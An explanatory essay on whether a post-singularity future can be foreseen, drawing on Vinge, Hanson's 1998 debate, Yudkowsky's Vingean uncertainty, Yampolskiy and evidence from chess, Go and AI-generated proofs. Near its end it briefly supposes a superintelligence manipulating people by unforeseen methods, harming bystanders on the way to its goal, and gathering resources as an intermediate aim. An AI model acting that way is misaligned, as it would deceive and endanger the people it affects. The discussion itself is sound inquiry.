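# How far the future beyond a technological singularity can be predicted

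## What is a technological singularity, and what is said to be hidden beyond it?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more capable than human ones take over from humans in driving progress. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its usual form and added the claim that people who live before the singularity cannot know what comes after it. Someone can expect machines to overtake humans and still think that much of the aftermath is foreseeable, as several of Vinge's best critics did.

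### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, through his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *Technological Singularity* and judged that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

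The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The usual word is now superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

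Whether the loop runs away depends on a ratio, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. One improvement then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth further round alone adds roughly 117 improvements, and the next round adds more. The loop's speed also depends on the delay in each round. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops in which AI improves its software, the technology of its chips and the production of those chips. The software loop is the fastest, and the chip production loop is the slowest because it requires building factories.

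Vinge applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the creation of Good's ultraintelligent machine. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he said that novelists who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress would slow down enough for the world to stay intelligible.

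Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, argues the case at greater length. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge expected one of them to succeed within about thirty years. He used an analogy to explain why he expected a break in history. Humans can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests them by letting animals live or die. Machines that ran such tests even faster would, he argued, leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

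The most quoted image in Vinge's essay, "an opaque wall across the future", is weaker evidence of unpredictability than its fame suggests. Vinge used it to describe what science-fiction writers felt when they could extrapolate no further, which doesn't prove that the future beyond that point is unknowable. He also described what might lie beyond the wall. The essay discusses posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far outside the human range. They would exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth, and copy and merge pieces of their egos. The essay also names human extinction as one possible outcome.

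### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a place where a function stops behaving regularly. In the familiar kind, the function grows without limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry defines the mathematical term this way. But a function can also lose its regularity and stay finite. The slope of the absolute value of *x* jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, and the jump can't be predicted from the left half of the graph. Vinge wanted the wider sense that includes such cases. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described a place where "some regularity property is lost", not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge had already called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the name.

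Some growth models do run to infinity, and they help to show what a singularity in a model is worth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi},$$

where *X* is the stock of knowledge, *g* a constant and φ the strength with which knowledge feeds its own growth. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and *X* stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity on a definite day. Take φ = 2, a starting stock of 1 and *g* = 0.02 per year: knowledge grows at a sedate 2 percent in the first year, doubles by year 25 and is infinite in year 50. Nobody need believe the last step. The infinity marks the date by which something the model leaves out must have taken over. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population in 1960, and it gave an infinite population on 13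 November 2026. Population growth had left the curve by the 1970s.

The astronomer Piet Hut (2017) concludes in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* that in physics, a predicted singularity has always been a sign that new laws set in, and that physicists can learn nothing more from it.

Writers on the subject tend to conflate two images from black holes, which involve different kinds of ignorance. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes them. The singularity itself is the point at the centre, where the known laws break down and a better theory might do better. The event horizon is the boundary around it, from inside which no light escapes. The known laws still work at the horizon, and physicists use them to calculate what happens to someone who falls in, but no signal from inside is available to check the calculation. Vinge's claim that old models "must be discarded" fits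 the centre, although the popular version of the claim took its name from the horizon.

That version is the event horizon thesis. LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the subject, defines it as the view that superintelligence will make the future strange and unpredictable in a different way from other new technologies, not just to a greater degree. Forecasters have always done badly at long range, so the thesis holds only if greater intelligence makes prediction fail in a new way.

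Unpredictability can also have causes unrelated to minds. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for situations such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push determines which valley it ends up in. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites Maxwell as a forerunner, but he was describing sensitivity to small disturbances, whereas Vinge thinks the future is unpredictable because of who is making it.

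### Several claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to examine the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that the word stood for at least three things, any of which could be true without the others. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who also took part, had sorted the versions differently, and Yudkowsky later identified three "schools" in his essay. The table compares their lists.

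| Who | Name | What it asserts | Bearing on foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Verticality | Technology comes to develop at extreme speed | None directly |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | People create superhuman artificial intelligence | None directly |
| Bostrom | Unpredictability | Past some date nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what physics alone implies | Denies it |
| Sandberg | Transcension | Humans turn into something completely different | Denies it, because the new beings are unknowable |
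| Sandberg | Inflexion Point | Progress follows an S-shaped curve and starts to slow | None directly |
| Sandberg | Prediction Horizon | After some date events become too weird to predict or understand | Denies it |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change | Technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves | Affirms it: people can predict arrival dates |
| Yudkowsky | Event Horizon | To know what a smarter mind would do, you must be as smart | Denies it |
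| Yudkowsky | Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence improves itself in a runaway loop | None directly, though it breaks extrapolated trends |

In four of the nine versions the future cannot be foreseen, and in one it becomes easier to foresee. Bostrom asked whether a singularity would have taken place if technology sped up and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the result rather well. He thought the answer was purely a matter of words, and regretted that anyone had made unpredictability part of the definition, since it created "a mental block". Sandberg had the same worry about Transcension, the grandest version and in his view the most dangerous, because discussions of it so often end with the claim that nobody can predict anything.

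Yudkowsky's schools each have a modest and a strong form. The modest forms hold that change accelerates, that smarter minds would make a stranger world, and that greater intelligence helps produce still greater intelligence. These claims are compatible, but the strong forms contradict one another. For example, extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds will neither surprise the forecaster nor speed up the trend. The Event Horizon school in its modest form holds only that the future will be far weirder than most science fiction, while in its strong form it holds that the future is "absolutely unpredictable".

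"Prediction horizon" also has a more measurable meaning than Sandberg's: the distance into the future beyond which forecasts do no better than chance or a simple base rate. This kind of horizon can be nearer for some subjects than for others, whereas a wall would block prediction of every subject at the same point. Much of the argument about Vinge is about whether he was justified in claiming a wall or a horizon.

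### When, whether, and what then

Forecasting the date of a singularity is different from forecasting its consequences, and the event horizon thesis concerns only the consequences. The date depends on things that people now do and can partly measure, such as chip-making, research budgets and software progress, while the consequences depend on minds that do not exist yet. So Vinge did not contradict himself when he gave a range of years for the event but said he did not know what would follow. For the same reason, a correct date would not be evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the aftermath.

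Whether a singularity is likely, or has already begun, is disputed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the growth it requires, in which intelligence keeps accelerating until machines exceed humans by several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and good ideas tend to get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept chips improving on schedule. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. Some leaders of AI companies now say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already here,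 and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. But Altman also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a weaker claim than the break in history that Thorstad disputes.

### Three ways of not knowing

"Unknowable" can refer to at least three different failures, and Vinge's writings contain all of them. His 1983 complaint that realistic extrapolation had become impossible was about failing to predict events. In the same passage he wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding", which is about failing to grasp how and why things happen. In his 1993 essay, he asks what becomes of the self once minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, and the difficulty there is imagining what it would be like to live that way.

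Predicting something, understanding it and imagining what it is like are separate abilities. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from long records, with no physical theory of what caused them. Geologists understand a great deal about earthquakes but cannot predict the day of the next one. Bostrom used a hypothetical case to separate imagination from prediction and understanding. Suppose someone knew that a future civilisation would rearrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible. That person would have foreseen something very important but would still have no idea how such pleasures feel. Bostrom allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, while many aspects of their behaviour remained predictable.

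The strength of Vinge's own claim varied. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity. In 1998, replying to Hanson's commentators, whose criticism was mostly aimed at this point, he distinguished a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim is that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable, and he thought it still very credible. He continued to favour the strong claim by intuition, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way. In slides from 2005, he described a future "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

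## Can a less intelligent mind predict a more intelligent one?

Vinge traced his doubts about foresight to a story he could not sell. He had published one about a chimpanzee with a computer-boosted brain, and he then tried a similar one about a human. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it and told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Unlike a clever chimpanzee, a character cleverer than the author has to do things the author would never have thought of. Vinge's account opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI.

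Two arguments generalize this writer's problem into a limit on foresight. One is based on a comparison between people and animals, and the other only on the definition of superintelligence.

### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge's favourite animal for the comparison was the goldfish. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A goldfish cannot understand what humans are doing.
2. Posthumans will be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above goldfish.
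3. Whether one mind can understand another depends on how far apart in intelligence they are.
4. Therefore humans will be unable to understand what posthumans are doing.

A goldfish can't predict much of what people do, but the size of the gap between humans and a superhuman intelligence is a guess. Vinge wavered about it. In September 1998 he compared the coming change to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, then added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. Those gaps are very different, because a chimpanzee that lives with people learns a good deal about what they want and when they will bring food.

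In the 1998 exchange, Hanson attacked the premise that understanding another mind depends on the size of the gap in intelligence. He noted that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to lack abstract thought, and they would fail just as badly with a much less intelligent human. People are general systems, so how well they understand another mind should depend mainly on how much they know about minds, which several sciences were already studying. Hanson acknowledged that one person can handle only so much complexity, but noted that groups already manage systems that no member could manage alone. He concluded that our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather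 than ending at a "sharp horizon".

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point about computers. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation that a machine can. Computers may differ enormously in speed and memory, but given enough time and memory, they can all carry out the same computations, which a wristwatch cannot. Sullivan thought that believing in a second jump like the one from wristwatch to computer, somewhere above the human level, was a matter of faith.

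This is an answer to the claim that people cannot understand posthuman thought even in principle. It is less useful for forecasting, because a forecast has to be made before the event. If people needed a thousand years of study to understand a superhuman plan, Hanson and Sullivan would be right that people could understand it, but the plan would still surprise everyone.

The goldfish argument also reaches a conclusion about understanding, but the event horizon thesis needs one about prediction. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) explored this difference in a post to the Extropians mailing list, where the debate continued after the formal comments. He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so saying that they don't understand humans is uninformative. But a butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its instincts embody a model of the world. Finney asked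 whether that model predicts humans at the level of detail it uses for everything else.

He thought it did so reasonably well. Butterflies avoid people as large animals, and they are right to, since some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without any idea of what a household is. By analogy, people might predict only those aspects of posthuman behaviour that they can describe in their own terms.

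Finney's insects are survivors, which makes the result look better than it is. Their instincts fit human behaviour because they evolved over a great many short generations. The dodo had no fear of people and was extinct within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge similarly observed that animals can evolve to cope with a new predator, but Stone Age hunters changed their methods faster than evolution could follow. So a simple mind can predict a far more complex one on the points that matter to it, provided that it or its ancestors have had long exposure. Nobody has had any exposure to posthumans, so people would have to reason about minds they have never met. Hanson thinks people can do this, although insects can't.

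### Vinge's retreat and what he kept

Under this criticism Vinge fell back on his mild claim, which he now worded as progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Hanson found the new wording "hard to object much to" and turned to timing. A few posts later he gave up ("O.K. Uncle"). He had hoped for a specific thesis to examine, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. That is a little unfair, since Vinge, by writing "qualitatively", still claimed a difference in kind from earlier revolutions. But the statement doesn't specify which forecasts will fail or how badly, so someone who believes in Hanson's fog can accept most of it.

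Vinge described a superhuman that he could imagine quite well. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but unconscious machinery would correlate vast amounts of information and pass up the results, so the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He borrowed the idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought of a mind as a society of simpler agents. People already depend on mental processes they can't observe, so this kind of mind would be an extension of the human one. If Vinge's picture is right, humans might understand what such a creature wanted without knowing why its intuitions were so good.

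On the mailing list, some people preferred to speak of a horizon, which recedes as the traveller advances. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it that way, but objected that the word implies the traveller remains the same person. He compared this to an embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, since the embryo's whole development is in it, but the change is so large that it seems wrong to call it moving on to a new horizon.

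Vinge had already heard the traveller's objection at a conference in 1982, when the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part in it. Moravec said, "I intend to ride that curve". When Vinge retold this to Orban in 2008, he conceded that his own claim might become moot if people grew smarter along the way. But he still placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and he returned to the example of the goldfish, which could not have understood what the two men were doing in the interview.

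Two years later, in notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) considered whether people now knew more about the world after the singularity. He thought the answer was "no", because the intelligence of the leading players would be beyond them. This reason again relies on the gap in intelligence, which Hanson had already argued is not enough. But Vinge had also come to think that the Cambrian Explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, might be a better precedent than the rise of humans. On that comparison, forecasters would have to deal with a great many new kinds of mind at once, as well as with minds more intelligent than their own.

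Moravec's plan does not help a forecaster, because the ability to understand each stretch of the curve on reaching it does not enable a person to describe it beforehand.

### The argument from the definition

Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute states the other argument in terms of chess. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level. (Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.) The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, made the same thought into a proof by contradiction:

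1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is equally intelligent.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only complete prediction. Someone who foresaw nine out of ten decisions would not necessarily match the superintelligence, since the tenth might be the one that mattered, so the proof does not show that such a person is impossible. It also does not apply to forecasts about the results of decisions. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability narrowly, as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and grants that people may still do better than chance. Unpredictability in this sense does not make the future "absolutely unpredictable",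 because people who cannot predict every action may still be able to predict something.

Even the narrow version needs two conditions from Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. The predictor must work without a machine's help, and the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent because the best moves are known, so greater intelligence gives the opponent no advantage.

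The condition about machines matters more than it seems to. A reader of the Arbital article objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its thinking. That person would find the right move without being good at chess. Being able to make the same decisions therefore implies equal intelligence only if intelligence includes speed. The inference also fails for anyone who has a second copy of the machine and can predict its moves by running the copy.

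More intelligent minds also struggle to predict the exact actions of less intelligent ones. No human can say which way a goldfish will turn next. Yampolskiy cites an AI that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them because it searches parts of a problem that they find hard to handle. If minds are often unpredictable in detail, whether or not they are more intelligent than the observer, then failing to foresee a superintelligence's every move is poor evidence of a break in history.

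### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can predict a smarter agent's exact moves. But he argues that the more capable people think an agent is, the less confident they should be about its next action and the more confident about where its actions will lead. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge, but the article explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

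Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, works out the idea using an imagined chess game between Kasparov, the stronger mind, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could see, and in any given position his guess would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he predicts that the game will end in one of the immensely many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. He could not describe the position that will occur, but his prediction still rules out all the draws and all the wins for Mr. G, and it would be wrong if the game ended in either.

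Chess players have a formula for this kind of belief. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo gives each player a number based on past results. If *D* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

For equal players, *D* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. The stronger player's expected score is 0.76 with a gap of 200 points and 0.91 with a gap of 400. With a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which means 99 points from a hundred games (for example, 98 wins and two draws). The formula uses only the players' ratings, so a spectator who can't tell a bishop from a knight can apply it to two players who have never met. The spectator can be most confident of the result when the gap is largest, but still can't predict the moves.

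A forecast of a game's result doesn't have to be built up from forecasts of the moves, as an example in Arbital shows. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose an ignorant observer gives each one a 5 percent probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and does something similar on every later turn. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using exactly the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue. The observer gives the same probabilities to both players' moves on every turn, but should still expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

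If, on each turn, the observer assigns 5 percent of its probability to moves that are in fact terrible blunders, RandomBlue will blunder about once in twenty turns and will have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of blundering at least once in 40 turns. Deep Blue will hardly ever blunder. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) objected that an observer who is certain Kasparov would never play some dreadful move should give it a probability of zero, so RandomBlue would never play it either. That works for dreadful moves the observer can recognise. The observer also knows that a great player will avoid the other blunders, but doesn't know which moves they are, and a list of probabilities for the next move cannot express that knowledge.

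When a move surprises the opponent, the opponent should expect to do worse than before if Deep Blue made it, but better if RandomBlue did. Deep Blue plays an unlikely move only because it rated that move above the expected one, so it has probably found something the opponent missed. RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery, so an unlikely move is probably a bad one.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that it was remarkable to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another correctly answered that anyone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up, but knowing the odds of each chess move does not tell an observer that Kasparov will win. A third reader had a better counterexample. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the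 temperature of the room for months ahead without being able to say when the heating will come on. On this view, the result is predictable because a mechanism corrects for whatever happens, and that mechanism may be far simpler than the person making the forecast.

The thermostat shows that a forecast of the kind Yudkowsky describes doesn't require the forecaster to match the agent's intelligence. The forecaster needs to know what the agent is steering towards, and the agent needs enough power to get there. For example, a thermostat with a small heater will not keep a room at 20°C if the windows are open in January.

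### What chess supplies and a singularity might not

Yudkowsky illustrated the conditions with a drive to the airport. A visitor to an unfamiliar city can predict that a friend will drive them to the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. The visitor must know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the city. The visitor does not need to know the city or the starting point. Chess meets these conditions unusually well because the goal is public, the rules are fixed, and thousands of past games measure the players' skill.

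Not knowing the agent's goal is the most serious obstacle to prediction. "Kasparov will win" rules out most of the ways a game can end, but "the superintelligence will get what it wants" rules out nothing if the speaker doesn't know what it wants. Arbital suggests that observers could infer an agent's goal from the results of its earlier actions and then expect similar results, but before a singularity there are no earlier actions to learn from. The designers of a superintelligence might know its goal because they had managed to build it in. Observers who don't know the goal could still expect some intermediate aims, such as gathering energy, because these may be useful for almost any goal.

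A known goal may also be too vague to help. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but Yampolskiy expects that in most real cases people will know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", and a great many incompatible futures fit that description. Even an exact goal can be hard to forecast from. In Bostrom's case of the pleasure-filled universe, it might be very hard to compute what arrangement of matter the goal would require.

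In chess, moreover, only the final position counts, however many pawns Kasparov gives up on the way. In the world, the steps taken toward a goal matter as much as the goal itself, because they affect people. Yampolskiy remarks that a desirable state can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. The visitor in the car can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will run over a cyclist. This weakens the reassurance in Vingean uncertainty more than doubt about the goal does, since it applies even when the forecaster knows the goal perfectly. People most want to know what would happen to them in a world run by greater minds, and unless their welfare is part of the goal, the answer depends on the moves.

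Some rules would still hold for a superintelligence. It would be subject to the laws of physics, just as even the best chess player has to keep a bishop on squares of one colour. People know some domains well enough to say what no intelligence could do in them. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, that nobody should expect even an arbitrarily smart agent to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is at the other extreme. It is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the tricks people have already found for manipulating one another often came as a surprise. An agent that wanted to persuade people might therefore have methods available that nobody has thought of.

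Skill would be the hardest to measure. An Elo rating is informative because the player has played many games against opponents who have played many others. A gap of 800 points predicts a score of 0.99, and that prediction is credible because past results have matched the formula, at least roughly. No comparable record exists for running an economy or redesigning a planet. The definition of superintelligence has no units and doesn't give the odds that such a mind would succeed at any particular task. Vinge once considered the idea that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success. In 1998 he accepted that Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in the exchange, had found clear goals that are not attainable, such as efficiently solving certain computing problems that are too hard even for a quantum computer.

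Surprises are also hard to interpret without a measure of skill. Deep Blue's opponent can take a baffling move as a bad sign only because they already know how good Deep Blue is. The same move from an unknown player could be brilliant or a mistake.

Predicting the winner from a rating gap also requires one player to be much stronger than the other. If a singularity produces many superhuman minds with different goals and about equal power, *D* is near zero and the expected score is near a half. An observer could then predict neither their moves nor the winner, even though the same reasoning makes a single dominant mind with a known goal fairly predictable.

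How much of this people could find out in time depends on how fast the change happens. If machines passed human ability over several years, observers could compare what the machines attempted with what they achieved, and build up something like a rating. Vinge called this a soft take-off, and in 1998 he told Hanson's commentators that in such a case speculation about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". In 2008 he told Orban that he could not dismiss a hard take-off, in which everything happens in about a hundred hours, as readily as his friends did. Forecasters would then have no time to collect a record, and could use only what they had worked out beforehand.

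## Can people understand what greater minds produce, or imagine how they would live?

Hanson argued in 1998 that human thought is general enough to make sense of higher minds, but he had almost no evidence to test the idea. Machines now outperform the best humans in several fields, and a few of those fields have good records of what people learned from the machines' results. This evidence is about understanding results after they appear, which is easier than forecasting.

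### What players learned from superhuman programs

The longest record comes from professional Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within a year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program, KataGo, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If those chances were 55 and 52 percent, the human's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the 3-point difference. The scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

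Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database. Before the superhuman programs, such a new move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

The researchers tested whether the players had simply memorised the machines' moves. They set aside the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although 99 percent of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21, and players could not have memorised the right answers to positions that had never occurred. Players even replied better when opponents had just departed from the program's preferred line.

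People evidently learn something general from a stronger player, but it is harder to tell whether they understand it. A professional can have a program evaluate any position immediately, and can repeat this thousands of times. That may train good instincts without supplying reasons, somewhat as evolution did for Finney's insects. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never used the programs, though a coincidence seems unlikely after 66 years of little change.

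Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach a machine's ideas directly. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, *z*, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. They searched for the simplest vector *v* (roughly, the one with the fewest non-zero entries) that satisfied

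$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-},$$

where *z*⁺ comes from the line of play AlphaZero preferred and *z*⁻ from a line it rejected. A vector that satisfies this for many pairs of positions picks out something that AlphaZero's plan increases. The researchers kept a vector only if examples of it helped another AI player to improve and if it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

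In one of the researchers' examples, Black's king is weakened, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers couldn't name the concept behind the plan without oversimplifying it, so they taught it through examples.

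Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's top grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's answers, and then solved a new set. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that the four scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, or 12 to 16 per phase, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. The preprint describes no group that practised without seeing the answers.

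All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. But the researchers had filtered the concepts for teachability before any human saw them. The experiment makes it plausible that the best human players can learn some of the concepts unique to the machine, but it doesn't show how many of the rest they could learn.

Whether people can understand what a greater mind produces depends partly on whether that mind arrives at concepts like ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although the program had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its detector identified ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85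 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the quality of play. The deeper layers may still hold human concepts in a form that the detector misses, or the network may have replaced them with something better.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because people expect a proof to explain as well as to convince. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding them, for example when the proof is written in the programming language Lean. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, whereas previously nobody could construct an enormously complicated logical proof without first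 seeing roughly why the theorem was true.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it seemed no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

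Some of her difficulty came from irrelevant citations and missing explanations, which a patient editor could fix, rather than from alien thinking. That same evening she could already describe the new ingredient, a bizarre recursive code with a test based on noise. She had made progress by asking OpenAI's model Astra to gather claims scattered through the paper into a usable statement. She thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", but also that a more natural proof might still exist.

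Other proofs used methods that readers already knew. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with a quite different object from the theory of dynamical systems. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, but he could see what the machine had done.

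People understand some new proofs much better than others. In November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can produce infinite values in finite time. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it with heavy use of AI, in a form that people can read. The second was the corresponding proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its broad strategy was clear, but the write-up still needed work. The strategy was to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The third, Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis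 (a statement about the distribution of prime numbers), existed only as Lean code.

Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that that code runs to 17.4 million lines. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it, and would probably finish with no idea why the theorem is true. Tao expected that digesting the proof would take some time, but a first analysis had already identified the areas of modern number theory on which it appears to draw.

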